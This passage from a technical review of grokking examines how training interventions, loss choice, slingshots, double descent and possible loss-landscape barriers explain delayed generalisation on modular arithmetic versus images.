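The routes did differ in how efficiently the resulting networks stored the features. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights to zero and measured the loss in accuracy. Some steadily trained addition networks could lose far more of their weights than grokked ones and still work. With stronger weight decay, the researchers could remove 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, about five times the compression they achieved with grokking. At that extreme, the units no longer represented the waves clearly. The advantage disappeared when they increased the number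 of examples per update from 64 to 200, and they found no clear difference on the magnetic patterns.

During the delay, the addition network's waves became clearer while its test accuracy stayed flat, but the pattern network's features didn't improve, and most of the change in its weights was shrinkage. Oversized starting weights may therefore be enough to explain the delay on the patterns, while the addition network also had to build its features.

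### Comparing the interventions

In the last column of the table, "memorising", "representations" and "recipe" stand for the three explanations. The recipe includes the design of the network.

| Change | Kept the same | Effect | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm held at 0.8 of standard (Liu and colleagues) | Addition task, transformer | Delay nearly disappeared | Recipe |
| Size of output scores (Truong) | Data, weight norm | Reproduced the norm's full range of delays | Recipe |
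| StableMax (Prieto and colleagues) | Data, network, no weight decay | Network grokked instead of only memorising | Recipe |
| OrthoGrad (Prieto and colleagues) | Addition task, network | Delay disappeared | Recipe |
| Learned activation function (Teney and colleagues) | Task, number of layers | About 10 times faster on addition, little gain in accuracy on images | Representations and recipe |
| Shorter input codes (Prieto and colleagues) | Addition rule, hidden layers | Delay disappeared | Memorising |
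| Random input bits (Miller and colleagues) | Rules, training settings | Delay grew roughly exponentially | Memorising |
| Twice the share of the table (Kataria) | Rule, other settings | Generalised about 4 times sooner | Memorising, but also compatible with the others |
| SAM added to weight decay (Harwani) | Data, network | Up to 4 times fewer epochs on addition, effect on any delay unclear elsewhere | Recipe, for arithmetic only |
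| Size of starting weights (Manning-Coe and colleagues) | Data and network within each task | Grokking began at 0.4 times standard on addition and 3 times on magnetic patterns | Recipe, with a threshold that may depend on the data |

None of these studies trained the same network with the same recipe on a series of tasks ranging from arithmetic to images. A study could do this by showing a network two handwritten digits and asking for the first digit, the larger digit or their sum modulo 10. All three tasks would use the same images and have ten possible answers. One image is enough to name the first digit. Knowing one digit helps to predict the larger one, but it gives no information about the sum modulo 10 if all pairs are equally common.

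If memorising is quickest only when there are no partial rules, the delay should appear mainly on the sum. If the recipe alone controls the delay, the delay should begin at about the same starting weight size for all three questions. Researchers could then replace the images with arbitrary symbols, one for each digit. If the representation of the inputs matters most, the symbols should produce longer delays than the images on the same question. The experiment would need to record the time to fit the training set and the time to generalise, using several random starts and starting weight sizes.

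## Why test loss rises before it falls

When a network groks modular arithmetic, its test loss usually rises while training loss falls, stays high for most of the delay, and drops when the network generalises. One possible explanation is that the network must cross a ridge between the memorising solution and the generalising one. This could account for the long delay on arithmetic, and images might not normally show a long delay because there is no such ridge.

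In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. The network had fitted its training set by step 1,000, so most of the rise came after that. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a similar transformer on modular division, also without weight decay. Its test loss fell, rose, and then dropped rapidly to almost zero.

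In the running example, Nanda and colleagues saw test loss rise as the network memorised the training data. It then stayed flat for a long stretch before falling between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. It ended at 0.00000024, the loss a network would have if it scored every right answer about 20 points above the alternatives. The flat stretch is probably due to weight decay, which keeps the scores from growing too large, a limit the division networks didn't have.

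### How confidence raises the loss

With 113 possible answers, a uniform guess has a loss of ln 113 = 4.73, while a network that gives the right answer a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. Accuracy can be at chance in both cases, so the loss can rise simply because the network becomes more confident in wrong answers.

Suppose that a network scores one answer z points above the other 112, which all have equal scores. Its loss on the example is

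ln(1 + 112e^(−z)) if that answer is right

z + ln(1 + 112e^(−z)) if that answer is wrong

Therefore, if a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong, with the same lead z on each, its test loss is exactly z higher than its training loss.

| Lead, z | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 5.56 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 10.005 |
| 15 | 0.00003 | 15.00003 |

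Increasing the lead from 10 to 15 points lowers training loss by 0.005 but raises test loss by 5. Training keeps increasing the lead even for that small gain, so test loss can keep rising long after the network has fitted its training set. Real networks are less uniform than this and often less confident on unseen examples, but their losses move in the same directions.

Nanda and colleagues' experiments on their trained network show how far a loss can exceed 4.73. When they removed the ten internal directions the network computes its answer from, the loss rose to 5.27. When they switched off the attention heads, which bring the two numbers together, the loss rose to 24.3, which corresponds to a probability of about three in a hundred billion for the right answer.

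The same calculation predicts a smaller rise on images. With a lead of 15 points, a network that gets 99% of unseen sums wrong has a test loss of about 15, while one that gets 5% of unseen digits wrong has a test loss of about 0.75. Test loss on arithmetic is therefore high partly because the network gets nearly all unseen sums wrong.

Test loss can be worse than chance even when test accuracy is well above chance. If the lead is 15 points on every example, a network with 68% test accuracy has a slightly higher loss than a uniform guess. Power and colleagues note that practitioners are used to seeing small gains in validation accuracy after validation loss has stopped falling.

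### The picture under squared error

With squared error, the targets are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. Summed over the 113 answers, the error is 1 if every output is 0 and about 0.99 if every output is 1/113. If the network outputs 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for everything else, the error is 2, so complete confidence in a wrong answer only doubles the loss.

Squared error also stops rewarding confidence once the right answer's output reaches 1. An output of 10 for the right answer would give a squared error of 81. Large weights can still produce extreme outputs on unseen examples, so the loss on one of them can exceed 2, but squared error doesn't keep pushing the scores up during training as the logarithmic loss does.

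Grokking doesn't seem to need the logarithmic loss. Varma's co-author Rohin Shah expects their results to be similar with squared error, because their theory depends little on the choice of loss. Levi and colleagues trained linear models with squared error. Test loss fell smoothly, but the models generalised late by the paper's accuracy measure, so a delay can occur without any rise in test loss. The choice of loss also makes it hard to compare the height of the rise across datasets, since Liu and colleagues used squared error for their main experiments on digits.

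### Why the rise doesn't reveal a ridge

A ridge can hold a network back only if it exists in the quantity that training reduces, which is training loss plus any weight decay penalty. Test loss doesn't affect the updates, because the network never trains on the test examples.

Call the quantity that training reduces J and the test loss T. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, the weights move in the direction −∇J, where ∇J is the list of slopes of J with respect to each weight. The two quantities then change at the rates

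dJ/dt = −|∇J|²

dT/dt = −∇T · ∇J

The first rate can never be positive, so J never rises. The second is positive whenever the slopes of T and J point in broadly opposite directions, so test loss can rise while J falls. This happens when the network can lower its training loss by becoming more confident in answers that are wrong on the test set.

For example, a simplified version of Varma and colleagues' simulation has two tables, one that memorises and one that generalises. Both are right on the training examples, so training loss depends only on their combined strength, but only the generalising table is right on unseen examples. Suppose there are 113 possible answers, and weight decay adds a penalty of 0.001 per unit of strength for the memorising table and 0.0005 for the generalising one.

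| Memorising strength | Generalising strength | Training loss | Penalty | Sum | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.727 | 0 | 4.727 | 4.73 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0051 | 0.0100 | 0.0151 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0051 | 0.0075 | 0.0126 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.0101 | 0.005 |

The sum falls all the way along the straight line from each row to the next, yet test loss more than doubles before it drops. This proves that test loss can rise and then fall without any ridge. It doesn't prove that real networks have such a path, since the penalty in this example is deliberately simple and the two tables already exist at the start.

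### A path with several rises and falls

Liu and colleagues' thought experiment on toy addition gives a more complicated path. If the decoder and the representation learn at the same rate η, the weight norm w and the messiness m change according to

dw/dt = −η × (slope of training loss along w + γw)

dm/dt = −η × (slope of training loss along m)

where γ is the strength of weight decay. Test loss appears in neither equation.

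Training first moves the weights from high training loss into a region where training loss is almost zero, then slowly along the edge of that region to the generalising solution.

Test loss falls and rises more than once along this path, a pattern Liu and colleagues call "multiple descent". The test loss has its own peaks and valleys, which the network crosses as it follows the gradient of its training objective. The path reduces the representation to a single coordinate, so it doesn't rule out ridges in the loss landscape over the full set of weights.

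*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) reports settings in which networks started to generalise, switched to memorising and then switched back to generalising.

### Slingshots

Sudden bursts in training loss are different from the long rise in test loss, although both can occur in the same run. Thilak and colleagues call the cycle that produces these bursts a slingshot. After a network has fitted its training set, the weights in its last layer grow rapidly while its internal features barely change. Training loss then spikes, the network gets some training examples wrong again, and the last layer's weights stop growing. The features change quickly at this point, and the cycle may repeat many times.

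The cause seems to lie in adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. When training loss is nearly zero, the gradients are tiny, but dividing by their size keeps the steps large. A small constant, ε, added to the divisor limits this effect. For a simplified optimiser in a bowl-shaped loss, Thilak and colleagues show that training is sure to settle if

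largest curvature < 2ε/μ

where μ is the learning rate. For plain gradient descent the limit is 2/μ. With their settings of μ = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the limits are 0.00002 and 2,000, so the adaptive optimiser is guaranteed to be stable only in an extremely flat bowl.

Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. Curvature peaked when the last layer stopped growing, and smaller values of ε produced more slingshots and earlier grokking on modular division. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and had still not generalised after 500,000 steps. Slingshots appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with ordinary gradient descent.

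Thilak and colleagues conclude that, without weight decay or a similar constraint, grokking almost always happens at the start of a slingshot. But slingshots aren't necessary in general, since many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers grokked without them when trained with weight decay. Thilak and colleagues also found that weight decay led to similar generalisation much sooner and without the instability.

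Nanda and colleagues induced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by calculating the loss with fewer digits. This fits the later finding that rounding errors cause spikes in long runs without weight decay.

A slingshot raises training loss because the optimiser takes a step that is too large for the local curvature. A smaller step might have followed a path with no rise, so the spike doesn't establish that there is a ridge, even though it is in training loss rather than test loss. Slingshots also can't explain the difference between datasets, because Thilak and colleagues saw them on CIFAR-10 photographs too, with training sets of 200 images and with the full set of 50,000.

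*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* reports that oscillations in training loss during the first 400 steps can help predict which arithmetic networks will generalise by step 10,000. This is a correlation across networks trained with different learning rates and strengths of weight decay, and these settings could affect the oscillations and the generalisation separately.

### Epoch-wise double descent

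Test performance can also get worse and then recover during training when some training labels are wrong, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) credits Nakkiran and colleagues with first reporting it in 2019. In the 2022 paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels, test error rose and then fell again in networks above a certain width, but did not fall again within 4,000 epochs in narrower ones.

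The effect depends strongly on the share of wrong labels. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the share of random labels from 0 to 10% in image networks of several widths. With no random labels added, test error fell steadily at every width. At 2.5%, a peak began to appear, about as large as the normal fluctuations during training. At 10%, wide networks had a strong peak, and their error was lower before the peak than at the end of training.

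*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) explains the pattern without a ridge. It models test error as the sum of two parts, each of which falls as the network learns something useful and then rises as it overfits. If one part reaches its minimum early and the other late, the total can fall, rise as the first part rises, and fall again while the second is still falling.

*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that noisy labels and different speeds of learning can produce double descent even in linear models. This is an especially clear counterexample to the ridge inference, because a linear model's training loss is bowl-shaped under either squared error or logarithmic loss and so has no ridges.

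Power and colleagues describe their test-loss curve as a double descent, and its shape is similar. But the arithmetic tables contain no wrong labels, and the network hasn't learned to answer unseen examples before its loss rises. In the image experiments with noisy labels, the share of wrong answers also goes up. Accuracy in the arithmetic runs is already near chance and has almost no room to fall, so only the loss rises.

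Epoch-wise double descent would produce the late recovery that Chou and colleagues saw on photographs with wrong labels, so the recovery is weak evidence that training on photographs involves the same process as training on modular addition.

### Faults in measurement

Some features of published curves come from how researchers plot them. Varma and colleagues reported brief spikes in test accuracy during semi-grokking, where a network generalises only partly, and left them for later work. Shah later said that a bug in the plotting code probably caused the spikes. Training loss also fluctuated in the same runs. Shah did not attribute this to the bug and had no specific hypothesis for it, but suggested that noise in training might make the network switch between two circuits of similar efficiency.

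A logarithmic time axis can also make the rise in test loss look longer, and the fall more sudden, than they are. In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss rises from step 100 to step 100,000, which is half the length of an axis that runs from 1 to a million but only a tenth of the training time. The improvement that follows looks abrupt on this axis, although it takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Pope made this objection to the idea that a network becomes confident very quickly once it finds the general rule.

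### When training loss rises

A rise in training loss would be more relevant than a rise in test loss, because training loss is part of what the network minimises. Pearce and colleagues saw training loss rise slightly just before a network generalised. They trained the network to report whether the first three digits in a sequence of thirty random 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. It first memorised its 1,200 training sequences using all thirty digits, and later generalised by ignoring the last 27.

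Pearce and colleagues explain the rise as a trade-off in which weight decay made the weights smaller but training loss slightly higher. Most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the generalising one, and test loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last connections to the distracting digits.

Their loss plots leave out the weight decay penalty, as many published plots do. If training loss rises by 0.002 while the penalty falls by 0.005, the plotted curve rises even though the sum of the two falls by 0.003. Liu and colleagues' path would also include a small rise like this, because training loss has to increase a little near the edge of the flat region before its slope can balance weight decay.

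Pope noticed a related pattern in a replication of Power and colleagues' work. Validation loss began to fall at about step 13,000, but the lowest values of training loss stayed level or rose until about step 23,000. Pope concluded that whatever was improving generalisation wasn't, at first, doing so by reducing training loss. Shah agreed that this was important and that Shah's own explanation hadn't predicted it. Training loss also spiked during this period, and Shah suggested that the spikes might be "failed attempts" to find the general circuit. The spikes could also be slingshots, which would not involve a search for that circuit.

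To detect a ridge between the two solutions, researchers would have to measure the sum of training loss and the weight decay penalty. A rise in that sum during one run would not be enough evidence, because a ridge separates the solutions only if the sum has to rise along every path between them.

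## Whether a barrier separates memorising from generalising

The height of a barrier between two solutions is the smallest amount by which a chosen quantity, such as training loss, must rise above its starting value on any path between them. A single path on which the quantity never exceeds its starting value is therefore enough to rule out a barrier.

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different quantities. Some use training loss alone, while others add the weight decay penalty. Physicists often use free energy, which also takes account of how many weight settings achieve a given loss:

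free energy = loss − T × log(volume of weight settings)

The temperature, T, is the strength of the random noise in training. This noise moves the network at random, so the network tends to end up in regions that contain many settings. At T = 0.01, a region e^100 times larger than another with the same loss has a free energy lower by 1. A path with constant loss can still have a free-energy barrier if it passes through a very narrow gap.

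The argument for a barrier uses terms from physics. Very clean water can stay liquid several degrees below freezing, even though ice is more stable at that temperature. The liquid is metastable, meaning that small disturbances die away and only a large enough one starts the freezing. Freezing is a first-order transition, an abrupt change between two states that can each survive small disturbances. It also shows hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the sample's history. Water cooled to −5 °C from room temperature may still be liquid, but ice warmed to −5 °C from a colder freezer stays frozen. If memorising were metastable, a network would generalise only after an unusually large random push, which could explain both the long delay and its sudden end.

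### A transition derived for two-layer networks

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) derived a first-order transition mathematically in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They considered networks trained with added noise until the weights reach equilibrium, where the weights still fluctuate but the probability of each setting no longer depends on how training began.

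In one task, a network had to imitate a teacher whose answers depended on a single weighted sum of the inputs and on the cube of that sum. For each hidden unit, Rubin and colleagues calculated the probability of Φ, the overlap between the unit's weights and the teacher's:

probability of Φ ∝ e^(−d × S(Φ))

Here d is the number of inputs and S is a curve that depends on the noise, the amount of data and the width of the network. With d = 150, a value of Φ is about 3 million times less likely than one where S is 0.1 lower. Nearly all units are therefore at the lowest points of the curve.

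When the noise is strong, the single lowest point is at Φ = 0, where a unit's weights are unrelated to the teacher's. As the noise weakens or the amount of data grows, two more low points, near 1 and −1, become as deep as the one at 0. Some units then take on the teacher's weights while the rest stay near 0, much as droplets form in a vapour. The researchers tested ensembles of 200 networks and found that the change became sharper as they scaled up the networks and data, as the theory predicts. They derived a similar transition for modular addition, using units that square their inputs and an extra weight penalty chosen to simplify the calculation.

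The theory describes where a network ends up at a given level of noise, not how long it takes to get there. For modular addition, it also assumes training on the whole addition table, which leaves no unseen sums to generalise to. It shows that a barrier can separate the two kinds of unit, but not that one delays a network in ordinary training.

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a transition in transformers trained on modular addition. In physics, a true transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a gradual change does not. They treated the modulus as the size of the system and trained 50 networks for each combination of modulus and training fraction. For each network, they measured how strongly the variation in its internal representations was concentrated in the five directions where it was largest.

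The rise in this concentration, at a training fraction of about 0.4, became sharper as the modulus grew. Networks near that point also differed more from one another at larger moduli, which favours a true transition. A first-order transition should split the networks near the boundary into two distinct groups. They formed only one, although another statistic pointed towards a first-order transition at the two largest moduli, 307 and 397. Bi and colleagues therefore leave the type of transition open. Their runs stopped at 40,000 steps, whereas Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise from less than a sixth of the table after millions of steps. The boundary near 40% may therefore partly reflect the training time allowed.

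### Networks trapped on purpose

The most direct case for a barrier during training comes from Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They used linear networks with three layers, for which they could calculate the barrier. Suppose that a feature has strength s in the data and the network has learned an amount m of it. Each layer then needs a weight of m^(1/3), and the three squared weights add up to 3m^(2/3). With weight decay of strength β, training lowers

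J = ½(m − s)² + (3β/2) m^(2/3)

Close to m = 0, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so J has to rise before it can fall. A network that hasn't learned the feature can therefore get stuck. With two layers, the penalty is proportional to m, and there is no barrier.

The data contained two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. To trap a network, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained it with weight decay so strong that it lost one or both features, then reduced the weight decay strength β to 0.32. A network that had kept one feature learned the other abruptly after about 5,500 epochs. A network that had lost both took more than 7,000 epochs to learn one and more than 10,000 to learn both. Networks that started from ordinary random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. Ersoy and Wiesner describe the trapped networks' delays as spanning two orders of magnitude.

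If noise carries a network over a barrier of height ΔE, the average waiting time is

τ = τ₀ e^(ΔE/T)

where τ₀ is a constant. In training on small batches, T is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, because a small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 random seeds for each. The logarithm of the time was almost exactly a straight line when plotted against 1/T, as the formula predicts.

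The barrier heights are less certain than the escape times. The slope of that line implies a barrier of 0.15, about fifty times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. But in their formula, those directions multiply every escape time by the same constant, which would leave the slope unchanged. The calculated value is also doubtful. With s = 0.8 and β = 0.32, the equation for J gives a barrier of about 0.028. It also gives J = 0.32 for the trapped state and 0.34 for the state the network escapes to, so the trapped state should be more stable. Either the equation or the stated settings don't match the networks they trained.

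In another experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner used only 25 training examples from a pool of 5,000, too few to show the weaker feature clearly. The network started with just the stronger feature. For about 1,500 epochs, test error stayed well above training error, then both fell sharply and test error came close to training error. The late drop in test error resembles grokking, except that the network had not fitted its training examples during the plateau. A linear network this small can't memorise 25 noisy answers, so its training error stayed high until it learned the weaker feature.

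Noise is also unlikely to have caused the escape in that run. When weight decay is weak, the equation for J gives a barrier of about β³/(2s²), or roughly 10⁻⁸ for β = 0.0025. The stated batch size of 64 exceeds the number of training examples, so every step used the whole training set and had no sampling noise, unless the researchers drew examples with repetition. A slow start would explain the plateau more simply, since a feature that depends on three layers grows very slowly while all of its weights are near zero.

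The main limitation is that Ersoy and Wiesner had to create the conditions that trapped the networks. Researchers who study grokking normally start from random weights and keep weight decay constant, and under those conditions the linear networks learned almost at once. The experiments show that a barrier can cause a long delay, but they don't establish that one causes the delay on arithmetic.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a similar exponential law on addition modulo 53. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked, and the time they took was only weakly related to the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising states. But a waiting time depends on the height of the barrier between two states rather than on this difference, and Lakkapragada leaves measuring that height to future work.

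### Curvature around the plateau

Other researchers have looked for signs of confinement in the shape of the loss around a network that has memorised its training set. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on six arithmetic rules modulo 97, and the transformers grokked four of them. Xu took two batches of examples, applied their updates in both orders and measured how far apart the weights ended up. If the loss had the same slope everywhere, the order would make no difference, so a large gap is a sign of curvature.

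The gap began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before the networks generalised. It grew at least 500-fold on the rules the networks grokked and at most 47-fold on the two they didn't. Xu concludes that curvature barriers hold the network in a metastable region until it escapes.

But the loss can curve sharply without rising along the path that training takes, as in a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downhill all the way. Xu's results fit this picture, because the attention weights moved mostly along a single direction and nearly all of the curvature lay across it.

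Xu also tested whether pushing the weights would help networks move from memorising to generalising. Every 50 steps, Xu moved the weights either in high-curvature directions or at random, by 50 to 500 times the length of a gradient step. All 27 runs generalised at about step 3,200, no sooner than without the pushes. If the networks needed a random push to cross a barrier, they should have generalised sooner. However, the pushes may have been too small, since gradients are tiny once a network has memorised its training set. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that boosting the same measure of curvature did speed up generalisation on two other tasks, one about translating commands into actions and one about nested brackets.

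More direct measurements suggest that the network can move downhill without first crossing a barrier. At the bottom of a closed basin, the loss curves upwards in every direction. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that it curved downwards in some directions while networks were learning several tasks. This suggests a saddle, a place where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The downward curvature was stronger with more weight decay, reaching about −63 with a weight decay of 1 and −17 with 0.1. It was also present without weight decay, but those networks did not grok.

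*Feature Lottery?* (2026) also describes the plateau as a saddle and argues that the strength of weight decay determines how long a network stays there. Three networks trained without weight decay remained at about 1% test accuracy. The paper calls the plateau metastable. However, a network can leave a saddle without crossing a barrier, though it may leave very slowly if the downhill direction is nearly flat or hard to find.

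### Counting the solutions

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no barrier. They trained the one-layer transformer from the running example on half of the table for each of three rules modulo 67. It grokked x + y and x² + y, but never learned x³ + xy² + y.

They then estimated the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their method moves a network through its possible weights and records the combinations it visits. It steers the network away from the most visited combinations until all of them come up about equally often. The amount of steering required for each combination reveals its relative volume. For x + y, this took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 GPU hours.

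On both rules that the network grokked, generalising parameter settings far outnumbered memorising ones at the same low training loss. The volume of settings did not shrink between the memorising and generalising ones, and the training loss did not have to rise. The most common test accuracy also changed continuously as training loss fell, whereas a first-order transition would normally produce a jump. On the rule the network never learned, even the most common settings failed to generalise.

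Zhang and colleagues compare grokking to the slow settling of glass. A liquid that cools quickly can solidify before its molecules have formed a stable pattern, and they then rearrange very slowly. Similarly, a network that lowers its training loss quickly may first reach a memorising solution, where the gradients are so small that it moves only slowly towards the more numerous generalising solutions. When the researchers held the weight norm at 30, which nearly removed the delay in generalising, training stayed close to the most common test accuracy at each level of loss.

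A system can settle slowly without an energy barrier. *Glassiness in a model without energy barriers* describes a model that settles extremely slowly because very few directions lead to lower energy, which Ritort calls an entropy barrier. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of an entropy barrier in their volumes, so they attribute the delay to small gradients.

Their evidence is strong for the quantities they measured, but it doesn't rule out every barrier. They reduced hundreds of thousands of weights to two numbers, and two settings of the weights with similar loss and accuracy could still be far apart, with a barrier between them. They also left the weight decay penalty out of the count, although their ordinary training runs used it. The barrier in Ersoy and Wiesner's networks comes entirely from that penalty, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

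Zhang and colleagues also go too far in claiming to have overturned Rubin and colleagues' result. In the theory behind that result, individual units jump from one state to another, but the number that have jumped increases gradually as the noise falls. The whole network's output therefore improves continuously, which is compatible with a smooth test accuracy curve.

### Swapping weights

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed up the comparison with glass by measuring how a network's weights move during the delay. They trained the same kind of transformer on x² + y modulo 67, using the whole training set at every step. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold during the first 100 epochs and about another hundredfold by epoch 10,000. After the network had memorised its training set, the weights moved in an almost straight line.

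Chan and colleagues tested how easily a network's training path could change by copying the network at different points in training and adding tiny random disturbances to each copy. Copies made at the start drifted apart, but copies made later stayed on nearly the same path. The researchers call this kinetic arrest, meaning movement nearly stops even though no barrier blocks it. Glass similarly becomes harder to rearrange as it ages.

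They then borrowed a method that physicists use to speed up simulations of glass. Whenever the path became too straight, they swapped the values of random pairs of weights within each layer, and undid the swaps if they raised the training loss above its initial value. With these swaps and no weight decay, networks generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training with weight decay. Adding large random noise to all the weights also made networks generalise sooner.

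The speed-up shows that the delay depends on how a network moves through its possible weights, but it doesn't rule out a barrier. A swap can carry a network straight over a barrier, and the limit on the loss was loose enough to allow a large rise. Random noise would help a network cross either a barrier or a nearly flat region.

The straight paths have a simpler explanation too. Weight decay on its own moves the weights in a straight line towards zero, and almost any smooth path looks straight over 20 epochs. The measurements therefore fit a slow drift at least as well as they fit the glass explanation.

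### Noise or weight decay?

The timing of grokking is a sharper test of whether a barrier exists. Suppose a network needs noise to cross a barrier, and the wait is 100 times longer than it would be without one. Halving the noise temperature T squares this factor to 10,000. If the network instead drifts as weight decay shrinks its weights, noise should hardly matter, and halving the weight decay should double the delay. The table below lists each account's predictions.

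| Change | Noise carries the network over a barrier | The network drifts under weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size doubled | 100 times as many steps | Almost no change |
| Learning rate halved | About 200 times as many steps | Twice as many steps |
| Weight decay halved | Depends on how the barrier changes | Twice as many steps |
| No noise at all | Never generalises | Almost no change |

In the barrier account, halving the learning rate halves both the noise and the length of every step.

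In Truong and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 97, cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the average time to generalise from 1,760 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 57. A simple drift would have taken 10 times longer. If a barrier had made the wait 100 times longer at the original learning rate, the same cut would have multiplied the time by more than 10^18. Even if a barrier caused all of the excess over 10, it would have lengthened the wait at the original learning rate by only about a fifth.

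Xu's results fit a drift even more closely. Cutting the learning rate 333-fold, from 0.01 to 0.00003, raised the average time to generalise about 680-fold. In a separate experiment, Xu cut the learning rate to a twentieth of its usual value and the weight decay to a tenth. Liu and colleagues' formula predicts that generalising would then take 200 times as long, and the time rose 197-fold, from about 2,900 steps to about 570,000. The match is partly luck, since Xu also changed the number of layers and another training setting. In Kataria's sweep of 384 configurations, the time depended less on the learning rate than a drift predicts, but the relationship was also far from exponential.

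These comparisons assume that the noise falls in proportion to the learning rate. This is a reasonable approximation for plain gradient descent but less reliable for AdamW, which rescales each update. Changing only the batch size would be a cleaner test, but none of these studies did that on arithmetic with weight decay. Still, the measured times are so far from the exponential prediction that a modest error in the noise level wouldn't explain the difference.

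The decline in the weight norm is further evidence of a drift. In a metastable state, the weights would fluctuate around fixed values until the network crossed the barrier. In ten of Truong and colleagues' runs, the squared norm instead fell smoothly throughout the delay, following an exponential curve almost exactly.

Training on the full set at every step is the simplest test, because it removes sampling noise. Nanda and colleagues' network in the running example grokked under these conditions, as did the networks of Zhang and colleagues and of Chan and colleagues, so random sampling can't have ended the delay in these cases. Chan and colleagues point out that, without added disturbances, copies of a network follow identical paths. Rounding errors and unstable steps can still disturb the weights, but many of Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without the bursts of instability called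 slingshots.

Noise may matter more when there is no weight decay to move the weights. Pope's network without weight decay, for example, generalised in the time allowed only with small batches. Chan and colleagues' networks with large added noise also had no weight decay. To test whether noise helped these networks over a barrier, researchers would have to vary the strength of the noise and see whether the delay changes exponentially.

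### Would barriers explain the difference between datasets?

Even if barriers are common, they would explain why grokking is stronger on arithmetic than on images only if they were higher or harder to avoid on arithmetic. Ersoy and Wiesner's theory suggests the opposite. It predicts one trapped state for each learnable feature, and they conclude that the potential for trapping grows with task complexity. Images have many such features, so image networks should have many places to get stuck and should learn in many separate stages.

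The same theory predicts no trapped states for modular addition, because it counts only linear correlations between inputs and answers, and over the whole table neither number in a sum is linearly correlated with the answer. A random part of the table contains some chance correlations, but learning those wouldn't help with unseen sums. The theory would have to be extended to non-linear networks to be useful for this task, on which grokking is clearest. Ersoy and Wiesner cite similar transitions in non-linear networks, but they haven't calculated the barriers for arithmetic.

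Their theory could still be consistent with smooth learning on images. Networks that start from random weights may avoid most of the traps, as the linear networks did. Weak weight decay would also keep the barriers low, since halving β reduces a low barrier to about an eighth of its height. But both arguments apply to any dataset, so neither explains why arithmetic should be different.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation has a similar gap, because their counts cover only arithmetic and can't show whether generalising solutions are easier to reach on images. Researchers could test this by repeating the count on a small set of handwritten digits, with standard and with enlarged starting weights. If test accuracy stayed close to the most common value at each level of loss when training from standard weights, but fell well below it when training from enlarged weights, the comparison with glass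 would also apply to the delays in generalising that researchers have induced on images.
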